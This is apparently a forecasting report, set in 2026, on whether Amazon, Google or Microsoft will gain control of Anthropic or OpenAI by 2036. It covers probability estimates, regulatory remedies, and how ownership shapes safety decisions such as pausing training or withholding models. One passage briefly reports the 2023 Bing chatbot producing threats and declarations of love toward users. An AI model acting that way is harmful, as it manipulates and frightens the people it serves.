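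- **Sell the shares.** Cloud companies could keep their own models but could not own part of a lab that they supply.
- **Serve everyone equally.** Cloud companies could keep both, but would have to offer outside labs the same chips, prices and delivery dates as their own teams.

The best argument for making cloud companies sell their stakes in the labs is that AT&T and MCI did better while the Bells were barred from long-distance service. But a lab can choose among several clouds, which weakens the case for a breakup. A ban on owning both a cloud business and a lab would also apply to Anthropic and OpenAI if they ever rented out their spare capacity.

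Google's engineers design TPUs and Gemini together, and separating the two could make both worse. Labs that rent chips from Google and Amazon would also lose out, since those companies presumably learn to make better chips by training their own models.

Forcing the clouds to sell their shares in the labs could backfire, though it sounds milder. At the offer price, Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic were worth about $308 billion, nearly four times what Anthropic raised in its listing. Selling that much stock quickly would push the price down just when Anthropic might need to raise more money. A cloud with no stake in a lab also has more to gain from restricting the lab's compute during a chip shortage, so a forced sale would reduce the clouds' economic interest in the labs but put the labs' compute at greater risk.

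An equal-treatment rule avoids that problem and is the most likely of the three to become law somewhere, perhaps through the European Commission's remaining investigation of whether the Digital Markets Act suits cloud services. Marciniak favours a similar mix of interoperability rules and publicly funded research capacity alongside ordinary competition policy. An equal-treatment rule would be hard to enforce during a shortage, though. If Google had 100,000 new chips and both Google DeepMind and Anthropic wanted all of them, a regulator would have to judge whose work deserved them or split them by a formula, and either way the government would be helping to decide which lab trains the next model.

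## A forecast for 2036

No rule that governments are considering would determine who owns Anthropic or OpenAI in ten years, so a forecast also has to weigh the labs' finances, their contracts and the history of similar companies. It needs questions that an outsider could answer at the end of 2036 without arguing about what "independent" means.

### Three questions with definite answers

1. By 31 December 2036, will Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta or Oracle have gained the power to cast most of Anthropic's votes or choose most of its directors?
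2. Will any of the five have gained the same power over OpenAI?
3. What share of the ten largest training runs that finish in 2036 will belong to labs that none of the five controls?

The forecast has to use a fixed list of hyperscalers, because SpaceX already rents out data centres on a large scale and people may well call it one by 2036.

The Anthropic question covers both votes and directors because the trust, not the general vote, chooses most of the directors. Amazon can't reach a majority by holding its shares longer or converting its notes, since neither would give it any votes. The answer can become yes only if the people who control Anthropic accept a deal or if its charter changes.

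The training question is the hardest to settle because labs publish little about their largest runs, and when a lab keeps training a model after release, it is unclear when the run ends. A workable rule is to rank models released in 2036 by all the computing used to make them, using Epoch AI's estimates, and to cancel the question if nobody can estimate that figure for at least eight of the top ten.

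### What other forecasters think

No question on Metaculus, Manifold or Polymarket, three large forecasting sites, seems to cover who will control either lab in 2036. The closest questions cover much shorter periods or are much vaguer.

In August 2026, Polymarket traders, who bet real money, put the chance that Anthropic would agree to a sale by the end of the year at 3% (*Anthropic acquired before 2027?*) and the chance that OpenAI would at 4% (*OpenAI acquired before 2027?*). Both markets count an agreement with any buyer, even if it later falls through. By early December, neither lab had announced such an agreement.

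These prices are weak evidence. A 3% chance every four months would come to 60% over ten years, which hardly anyone believes. The Anthropic market had attracted less than $30,000 of trading, and a trader who put $10,000 on "no" at 97 cents would have made only about $310, so traders had little reason to correct a small error.

On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, *OpenAI collapses or gets acquired before IPO?* stood at 5% with 13 traders, even though it also counts a failed or withdrawn listing as a yes. It doesn't cover what happens after OpenAI lists. Among named analysts, Sebastian Mallaby has made the clearest prediction, with his July 2027 deadline for OpenAI.

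All the probabilities from here on are original estimates, not figures from a market or a cited source.

### From a yearly chance to a ten-year chance

If a lab has a 3% chance of being bought each year, it has a 97% chance of getting through one year and a 0.97 × 0.97 chance of getting through two. For an annual hazard h, the chance of a purchase within ten years is therefore:

1 − (1 − h)¹⁰

| Annual hazard | Chance within ten years |
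|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 18% |
| 3% | 26% |
| 6% | 46% |

The past cases give quite different acquisition rates. The rates below count only purchases by a supplier, a partner or, for the AI labs, a hyperscaler.

| Past cases | Evidence | Annual hazard | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customers that compete with their host | None of five bought | 1.5% | 20% |
| Companies whose partner owns a minority stake | 5% to 10% bought in a decade | 0.8% | 30% |
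| Chip designers without factories | One purchase in 130 company-years | 0.8% | 15% |
| Long-distance telephone companies | Two purchases in 42 company-years | 4.8% | 10% |
| Earlier AI labs | One purchase in 49 lab-years | 2.0% | 25% |

The risk could be above zero even though none of the five cases ended in a purchase, so the estimate in the cloud row includes one imaginary purchase and one imaginary survivor. That gives one purchase in seven cases, or 14% over a decade.

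Minority stakes get the most weight because they look most like Amazon's and Google's ties to Anthropic and because the evidence on them covers thousands of alliances. The earlier AI labs come next because they are in the same business, but their rate depends entirely on Google's purchase of DeepMind. The lists of chip designers and cloud customers both favour companies that did well, which is a reason to discount them. The telephone companies get little weight because their suppliers were close to local monopolies.

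The weighted average is about 1.6% a year, or 15% over ten years. Raising the telephone weight from 10% to 30% would make the ten-year figure 21%. Counting the licence-and-hire deals that hyperscalers made with Inflection, Adept and Character.AI would make it 28%. But those three labs were far smaller than OpenAI and Anthropic, so 15% is the better starting point.

Assuming a constant hazard is also crude, because a lab with plenty of cash is at much less risk than the same lab after a failed share sale.

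### The chance of a funding crisis

A simple way to allow for this is to consider two cases, one with a funding crisis and one without. A funding crisis here means that a lab can't cover the next year's bills with its own cash and money from investors who aren't also its suppliers.

A 30% chance of such a crisis at Anthropic by 2036 seems reasonable. The company has roughly $264 billion in cash and credit, and could probably get through the rest of this decade even if its revenue stopped growing. As Sean pointed out, its minimum payments to the three big clouds also fall due only as the clouds deliver the capacity, so a late data centre would delay some of those payments. But if compute spending keeps outgrowing revenue, the money could run out in about three years, well before 2036.

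In a slump, Anthropic would get less help from suppliers just when it needed it. It would miss the revenue targets tied to Google's remaining financing, and new Broadcom notes would cost more if Anthropic were in breach of its agreement.

OpenAI's chance of a crisis is higher, at about 50%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that its annualised revenue is about 20% below its own expectations. Landymore reports that in September OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, reports that one financial adviser said none of their wealthy clients wanted to invest in the current round.

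However, a source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last almost three years at this year's burn of $45 billion, much longer than OpenAI's fundraising trouble suggests. Mallaby's deadline of July 2027 therefore looks too early, even if he turns out to be right about the direction. OpenAI's sales to businesses also doubled in the third quarter, on an annualised basis.

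### What would happen in a crisis

A crisis leads to absorption only if three further things happen.

1. **Cheaper remedies fail.** The lab can't get by through slower spending, late payment or a sale of non-voting shares. The chance is about 50% for Anthropic, which hasn't yet committed to much of its future spending, and 60% for OpenAI.
2. **A hyperscaler makes the deal.** The alternatives are another kind of buyer, a government rescue or bankruptcy. A hyperscaler has the most to lose if the lab stops paying for compute, so its chance is about 60%.
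3. **The deal goes through.** The lab's controllers accept it and no regulator stops it, or the hyperscaler avoids both obstacles by hiring the staff. The chance is about 70%.

Multiplying these gives 21% for Anthropic and 25% for OpenAI. The first is close enough to 20% that it makes no difference.

Without a crisis, the chance of absorption is about 2% for each lab. Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above the offer price in early December, valuing the company at about $1.6 trillion, and its leaders don't want to sell. The cloud companies also have other ways to get good models. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, that week to a good reception, according to Forlini. Still, the leaders and their wishes could change in ten years.

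| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Funding crisis by 2036 | 30% | 50% |
| Absorbed if there is a crisis | 20% | 25% |
| Absorbed if there is none | 2% | 2% |
| Absorbed by 2036 | 7% | 14% |

For Anthropic, the crisis branch contributes 30% × 20% = 6 percentage points and the other branch contributes 70% × 2% = 1.4 points. For OpenAI, the crisis branch contributes 12.5 points and the other branch contributes 1 point.

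These inputs are soft, so it is worth changing them one at a time.

| Input | Range | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding crisis | 15% to 50% (Anthropic), 30% to 70% (OpenAI) | 5% to 11% | 9% to 18% |
| Absorbed if there is a crisis | 5% to 50% | 3% to 16% | 4% to 26% |
| Absorbed if there is none | 0.5% to 7% | 6% to 11% | 13% to 16% |

For both labs, the forecast depends most on the chance of absorption in a crisis. That input also has the least evidence behind it, because no hyperscaler has ever had to decide whether to rescue a customer that was recently worth more than $1 trillion. Studying how suppliers, trustees and courts would behave in a rescue should therefore improve the forecast more than refining revenue projections.

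The tree gets three-quarters of the weight and the 15% base rate gets one-quarter, because the tree uses evidence about these two labs, while the past cases behind the base rate mostly involve much smaller companies. This weighting raises Anthropic's figure to 9% and leaves OpenAI's at 14%.

### Five outcomes

The labs will probably not be bought, so the forecast splits that outcome in two. A lab counts as having its own infrastructure if more than half of its compute comes from data centres that it owns or leases directly. Any other lab that has not been bought counts as dependent, even if it rents mostly from neoclouds. Each cell in the table gives a central estimate and a plausible range.

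| Outcome at the end of 2036 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbed by a hyperscaler | 9% (6–16%) | 14% (6–23%) |
| Independent with its own infrastructure | 33% (18–48%) | 20% (10–33%) |
| Dependent but not owned | 41% (27–57%) | 43% (28–57%) |
| State-controlled | 7% (2–15%) | 7% (2–15%) |
| Failed, or merged with another lab | 10% (4–20%) | 16% (7–28%) |

The absorption ranges come from the widest row of the sensitivity table. The others are judgements.

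Anthropic has a better chance than OpenAI of running on its own infrastructure because it has the money and has already started. Forlini reported that Anthropic expects Anthropic Direct to "represent a growing share" of its investment in compute. The programme's five-year rent is already larger than Anthropic's ten-year minimum commitment to Amazon. But Anthropic's contracts with the clouds last well into the 2030s, and the clouds will probably keep adding capacity faster than a lab can lease buildings. OpenAI has leased a huge campus from SB Energy and designed its own inference chip, but it has less money to get its announced data centres running.

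The row for failures and mergers includes a purchase by any company that isn't a hyperscaler, and SpaceX, which already owns a lab, is an obvious candidate. OpenAI's 16% comes mainly from the crisis branch. Its chance of a crisis that less drastic remedies can't fix is 50% × 60%, or 30%. Purchases by hyperscalers account for about 13 points of that, which leaves about 17 for other buyers, bankruptcy and a government rescue.

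State control is the outcome on which public forecasts differ most from this report's estimates. Manifold's *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* stood at 23% for control before 2030, with 23 traders. That question is broader, because it would resolve yes if the government gained dominant control over one frontier model. Recent events point both ways. In June 2026 the government imposed an export control on Anthropic's models, but the Pentagon was then trying to stop using them. According to Fortune, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that in August a federal court ruled that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of the company was unlawful retaliation. These disputes suggest that the government is still some way from running Anthropic. This report's 7% estimate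 mostly reflects how much more the government might want control if AI became decisive in a war.

About a third of the absorption risk comes from licence-and-hire deals, which leave a lab's votes where they were. The answers to the three questions are therefore:

| Question | Estimate |
|---|---|
| A hyperscaler controls Anthropic's votes or board | 6% |
| A hyperscaler controls OpenAI's votes or board | 9% |
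| Share of the ten largest runs by labs no hyperscaler controls | 45% (20–70%) |

The last estimate starts from the end of 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI had 58% of the compute in use at the five leading labs. The risk of absorption lowers that figure by about six points. The rest of the reduction allows for Google and Meta building compute faster than the others can rent it, partly offset by new labs and Chinese labs. The range is wide because one lab could easily account for three of the ten runs.

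If the two labs' fortunes were unrelated, the chance that a hyperscaler absorbs at least one of them would be about 22%. But a downturn would hit both, so their fortunes are linked and the chance is probably a little lower, perhaps 19%.

### How each view would change the inputs

A supporter of the absorption view would set all three inputs higher. Mallaby's argument is mostly about the chance of a crisis. The hold-up theory also implies a higher chance of a merger without a crisis.

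A supporter of independence would answer that Anthropic has already shown that a lab can raise money from the public. They would add that a lab in trouble has better choices than selling itself to a competitor. Someone who expects dependence without ownership might accept the stated chance of a crisis, but would expect the suppliers to respond by lending money and buying non-voting shares.

| View | Crisis (Anthropic / OpenAI) | Absorbed if crisis | Absorbed if none | Result (Anthropic / OpenAI) |
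|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 50% / 80% | 60% | 8% | 34% / 50% |
| Independence | 15% / 30% | 10% | 1% | 2% / 4% |
| Dependence without ownership | 30% / 50% | 10% | 1% | 4% / 6% |

These results leave out the base rate. The absorption view gives a probability about ten times as high as either of the others, so ten years of evidence should distinguish it from them fairly clearly. The other two views hardly differ on the tree. They disagree about how the labs will get their compute, and a supporter of independence would move perhaps 20 points from the dependent row to the one above it.

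### Dates to watch

OpenAI's finance chief told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). If OpenAI raises $50 billion or more in the listing, mostly from investors that aren't its suppliers, its chance of a crisis should fall to about 35% and its chance of absorption to 11%. If it hasn't listed by the end of 2027, those chances should rise to about 65% and 16%.

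Amazon's remaining notes would convert into about 1.55 billion Anthropic shares. According to Cape Fear Advisors, they convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under Amazon's 12% ownership cap, and Anthropic repays any that are left when they mature. Very little room will open by itself, because each 100 million new shares Anthropic issues would let Amazon convert only about 14 million. Converting everything would take roughly 11 billion new shares, compared with the 13.2 billion now outstanding. Amazon will therefore have to waive the cap, sell some of its existing shares or take repayment. A waiver would raise its economic interest but give it no votes. A request to swap the shares for voting stock would be a far more serious sign that Anthropic was losing its independence.

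The remaining $15 billion of Amazon's financing offer to Anthropic expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", according to Amazon's quarterly filing as quoted in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If the November 2026 listing counts as one, the offer ends in May 2029. If Anthropic had to give Amazon new control rights to extend it, that would be a bad sign for Anthropic's independence.

OpenAI (2026) announced in April that its capped payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030, regardless of its technological progress. From 2031 Microsoft will have less to gain from OpenAI's growth, so it may sell down its stake or seek closer ties.

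The most important date for OpenAI is 2032, when Microsoft's licence ends. Until then, the licence is one reason Microsoft doesn't need to buy OpenAI. If Microsoft's own MAI models are still well behind by 2031, it will badly want an extension, and OpenAI will be in a strong position to negotiate unless it is short of money. An extension on ordinary commercial terms would be good evidence that the two can stay tied together without a takeover.

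Anthropic's contract with Microsoft ends in June 2033 and its contract with Google ends in July. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so the replacement terms should be settled between January and July 2032. Those terms will be a good test of the hold-up theory. If Anthropic renews for a smaller amount because it has moved work to its own data centres, its chance of ending up in the row with its own infrastructure should rise well above 33%.

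**April 2036: Anthropic's contract with Amazon.** This date falls eight months before the questions close, but the talks will probably happen in late 2034 or early 2035. By then, Anthropic will owe no more minimum payments to Google or Microsoft under today's contracts. If it can't credibly threaten to move its remaining work away from Amazon then, it probably won't be able to by the end of 2036.

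## What control of a lab changes for safety decisions

The forecast is that the hyperscalers have less than a 10% chance of controlling the votes or the board of either Anthropic or OpenAI in 2036. Whether that is good for safety depends on who would make the hard decisions instead, and whether they could afford to make them. The main decisions are whether to delay a training run, withhold a finished model, refuse a customer, or let outside evaluators see what happens inside the lab.

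| Decision | Absorbed by a cloud company | Independent with own infrastructure | Dependent but not owned | State-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a training run | The parent | The lab, which still owes its rent | The lab, which still owes its cloud payments | The government |
| Withhold a model | The parent | The lab | The lab, unless a partner already has a licence to it | The government |
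| Refuse a customer | The parent | The lab | The lab, though a marketplace may object | The government, which may be the customer |
| Admit outside evaluators | The parent | The lab | The lab, with the cloud's consent for visits to its data centres | The government |

"The lab" here means managers who answer to a board. The trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and the Foundation appoints OpenAI's. If a lab were absorbed, its managers might still make all four decisions day to day, but the parent company could overrule them.

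### Delaying a training run

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training and needs the most chips at once. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

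Anthropic owes its cloud suppliers money whether or not it trains anything:

1. Spread evenly over the contracts, the minimum payments come to about $16.5 billion a year for Google and $11.0 billion for Amazon, by Sean's arithmetic.
2. Together that is $27.5 billion a year, or about $2.3 billion a month.
3. Six weeks is about 1.4 months, so the delay spans about $3.2 billion of payments.

Adding Microsoft's minimum raises the figure to $3.9 billion. The even spread also understates the near-term bill, since Anthropic's commitments of every kind for the twelve months after September average about $8 billion every six weeks.

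Anthropic would have owed the same money if it had trained the model on time, so none of this is a loss caused by the delay. The delay frees the chips to serve customers instead. In the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and took in $16.3 billion of revenue, or about $6.80 for each dollar spent. Suppose the delay frees chips that cost $800 million over the six weeks. At that average rate, using 15% of them to serve customers would bring in $800 million. The next customer probably brings in less than the average one. There also have to be customers waiting, but Anthropic says it is short of compute.

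The larger cost is the delay to the new model. If the model would have raised Anthropic's annualised revenue of $68 billion by a fifth (an invented figure), a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion, and more if customers signed with a rival. Lower revenue could also put Google's remaining financing at risk, since that depends on revenue targets. If Google owned the lab, it would face no minimum payments or financing conditions, so a delay could cost it less than it would cost an independent Anthropic. But Google's search, office and cloud divisions would also be asking for the model.

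Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining may achieve less than its cost suggests. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the time and chips for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway, which outsiders can't easily check. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

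Lifland expects more from a second measure, Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. In his model, keeping to this wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A lab can make its own researchers wait, but not a partner that has its own copy of the model.

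### Withholding a model

Microsoft had such a copy of GPT-4. In February 2023 it added a chatbot based on an early version of the model to its Bing search engine, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. Within days users published conversations in which the chatbot produced threats and declarations of love, and Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions.

*The New York Times* reported in 2024 that Microsoft had also run an earlier test in India, using an early version of GPT-4 before its joint safety board with OpenAI had reviewed it. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. Although OpenAI was a stand-alone lab at the time, a partner with a licence could still release its model first. Microsoft's licence runs until 2032.

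The Bing release is weaker evidence that stand-alone labs are more careful, because OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to the public ten weeks before and its leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recommends removing that power. The index also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the consent of Google's executives. At both companies, executives with products to sell seem to have the final say.

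Cloud partners lose money when a lab withholds a model, even if they have no say in the decision. If a model would bring in $10 billion a year, with 44% of sales going through cloud marketplaces that keep 16%, withholding it would cost the clouds about $700 million a year in fees. That is small compared with Amazon's and Google's other income from Anthropic, so it's unlikely to make them press hard for a release.

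Governments have already taken over part of this decision. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, then restricted OpenAI's (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). At the government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #77*). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say the MONITOR Act would largely write this practice into law. If it passed, a lab or its parent could still hold back a model that the government would allow, but could not release one that the government had refused.

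### Refusing a customer

The clearest test of this decision is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began in February 2026. Anthropic was concerned that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, and Amodei would not back down. President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar it from Defense Department work.

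Two courts have since ruled differently on two versions of the label. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a designation made under a different rule. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

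Google signed a hosting deal with Anthropic in March and Amazon signed one in April, though both could have distanced themselves from the lab to protect their own government business. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), so the cloud providers clearly kept selling Claude. After the September ruling, CCIA, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, voiced concern in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026).

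This was a fairly easy test for the clouds because the label covers only defence work, so they could still sell Claude to everyone else. A broader ban would have forced them to choose. Amazon's behaviour was also mixed, since its chief executive raised concerns with the government about an Anthropic model before the June restrictions.

Refusing hurt Anthropic, and the company told investors it might be hurt again. Its prospectus warns that its public positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company also expects to keep speaking out on AI policy. If Amazon, Google or Microsoft had owned Anthropic, the parent would have made the decision. All three sell cloud services to the Pentagon and would have been risking a much larger business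 than Anthropic's. A rich parent could better afford a fight with the government, but having more business at risk would give it less reason to start one.

### DeepMind's promises from Google

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly won a promise that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board. Google never published the names of the board's members. In February 2025, it dropped the passage of its AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and surveillance.

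The founders also spent years asking Google for more independence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that they had wanted a separate legal structure, perhaps like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring without agreeing. Two years later it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind.

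Grossman and Hart's theory predicts this result, because an owner can't make a binding promise not to use powers that no contract lists. After the sale, DeepMind's founders could threaten to leave but had little else to bargain with. A lab that wants lasting protection should therefore get it before the sale, in a form that someone outside the parent company can enforce.

It is harder to say how the failed talks affected safety. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis still runs the lab, and in September 2026 he publicly backed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. The Future of Life Institute found that the stand-alone labs Anthropic and OpenAI, like Google DeepMind and Meta, had reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, though with some limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But as a stand-alone lab, Anthropic could still keep its remaining limits when the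 Pentagon objected.

### Microsoft and the OpenAI board

OpenAI's non-profit board had the power that DeepMind's founders wanted, and it answered to no investor. But when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it couldn't keep the company together without him.

Microsoft's offer to hire the staff made their threat to leave much more credible. More than 700 people could have continued nearly the same work on Microsoft's machines, instead of having to find new employers or raise money for a new lab that would still have needed an enormous amount of computing power. The board would have been left with a company that had few employees and depended on Microsoft for all its compute.

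However, the staff also had their own reasons to want Altman back, including a planned sale of employee shares. The board said that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, but never said that it had acted to stop a particular model or training run. So the episode is good evidence about who could remove OpenAI's chief executive, but weaker evidence about who could pause its research. Microsoft later took a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

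A similar crisis would probably go differently in 2026. OpenAI now buys compute from several companies, and Anthropic has never relied on one supplier as OpenAI did then. A board that fired its chief executive could still lose the lab's staff, but more than one cloud company could hire them or keep supplying the lab.

### Admitting outside evaluators

Outside evaluators cost a lab much less than a delay or a lost customer. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies take in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who have roughly an employee's access and can check whether a company's safety practices work as described. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and has since begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

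Ownership seems to matter least for the decision to hire outside auditors. Google and SpaceX, which own integrated labs, have agreed to do so under the White House accord, as have Anthropic and OpenAI. Ownership would matter more for how much the auditors see. At an integrated lab, the same model may run inside a search engine and an office suite, so auditors would need access to other parts of the parent company. At a lab that rents its chips, they would need a cloud company's help to check who can physically reach the machines that store the model.

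Evaluators also need a way to make a company act on what they find. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison with banking supervision because a lab's evaluators, unlike bank regulators, can't impose serious penalties. Unless a law adds penalties, the people who control the lab decide what happens to a critical report.

### Investors and rivals

Control by founders doesn't free a lab from commercial pressure. Karpf notes that Amodei was worried enough to ask the industry to slow down but not to delay Anthropic's listing. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as playing down the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He concluded in October that Anthropic would admit evaluators even if other labs didn't, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

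A month later Anthropic delayed its training run anyway, so he was at least partly wrong. The delay is the best evidence so far that a listed stand-alone lab can make a costly safety decision by itself. But Anthropic had raised $81 billion less than two weeks earlier, and its founders held a secure majority of the general vote. A lab that was short of money might not have delayed.

Rivals limit how long a lab can wait. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week wait would use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic has argued that a lab which stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer, according to a summary from Fudan University. Anthropic wants any pause to include all the leading labs and a credible way to show that each has slowed. In the Scientific American article *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving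 itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he doubted that Anthropic's call for a pause was genuine.

Earlier promises have not lasted well under this pressure. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Ownership doesn't explain the change, since Anthropic and OpenAI are stand-alone while Google DeepMind and Meta are integrated. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

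### Would fewer owners race less?

If rivalry is the problem, mergers between labs might help. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) examined this in *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. Felstead cites the paper for the conclusion that enmity between developers makes a disaster more likely. In the model, each lab has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A lab's speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest lab wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

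A lab values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a lab thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. When the labs know each other's capabilities, the result follows in a few steps:

1. The leading lab is ahead by Δ in capability and chooses safety s.
2. The second lab can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then the value it can expect.
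3. If the second lab stays behind, it expects s × (1 − e).
4. It stays behind as long as s × (1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means that s is at most Δ ÷ e.
5. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1.

So the race is safest when the leader is far ahead and the labs don't mind losing to each other. The effect of a merger depends on which labs merge, as in this example with invented capabilities and enmity set to 0.5.

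| Situation | Capabilities | Lead | Safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate labs | 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The leader buys the second lab | 1.0, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| A cloud with no lab buys the second lab | 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The same cloud also gives it more chips | 1.0, 0.95, 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% |

If Google bought Anthropic, the race would lose a leading lab, as in the second row. If Amazon or Microsoft bought a lab, the number of serious competitors would hardly change, because their own models are well behind. Their money might even narrow the gap between the labs. The safety argument for absorption is therefore strongest for a purchase by Google, which competition authorities would also find easiest to challenge.

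Having shareholders in common might also reduce enmity between labs. Amazon owns part of both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it gains whichever one wins. Lowering enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 in the first row would double the safety level to 0.4. But Amazon's Anthropic shares carry no votes, and the people who decide how fast Anthropic moves have no stake in OpenAI's success.

The distinction between a merger that removes a leading competitor and one that only gives a competitor a richer owner is useful, but the numbers themselves mean little. A real race has no single finish line, and a lab can lose customers over an unsafe release long before any disaster, so even bitter rivals have some reason to be careful. Some safety work also makes an AI model more useful.

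### Agreeing to slow down

Separate labs could instead agree to slow down together. They came close on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind said publicly that they agreed with it. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press.

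The subscribers have to show an actual agreement, because each company may lawfully slow down on its own and say publicly that slowing down is wise. Anthropic's training delay is lawful for the same reason. But, as Felstead argues, the possibility of an antitrust case can discourage cooperation even if the case would fail. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one.

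Common ownership removes this risk inside one company. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other under the main American law against such agreements. The ruling wouldn't cover Amazon and Anthropic today, since Amazon owns only 14.6% of Anthropic. If one of the four companies in the lawsuit bought another, the number of rival pairs among them would fall from six to three, so a slowdown across the whole frontier would still need an agreement between competitors or a law that required it.

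Ownership also affects whether a lab can help a competitor. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another careful project and start helping it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The Foundation's directors could keep that promise even at great cost to OpenAI's investors. If OpenAI were a division of Microsoft, its managers would need Microsoft's permission to help a rival, which might be Google.

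### The clouds as a check

A cloud company could restrain a reckless lab. It can see roughly how much computing the lab uses, and it can withhold new chips, which is the kind of penalty Karpf finds missing. Take-or-pay contracts also leave it with little reason to oppose a delay. Google collects its minimum payments whether Anthropic uses the chips to train a model, to serve customers or not at all.

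The closest example is Amazon's complaint to the government in June about Anthropic's model. If Amazon's concerns were sound, a partner with inside knowledge served the public. But Amazon also sells competing models and owns part of OpenAI, so outsiders can't tell how much of the complaint was about safety.

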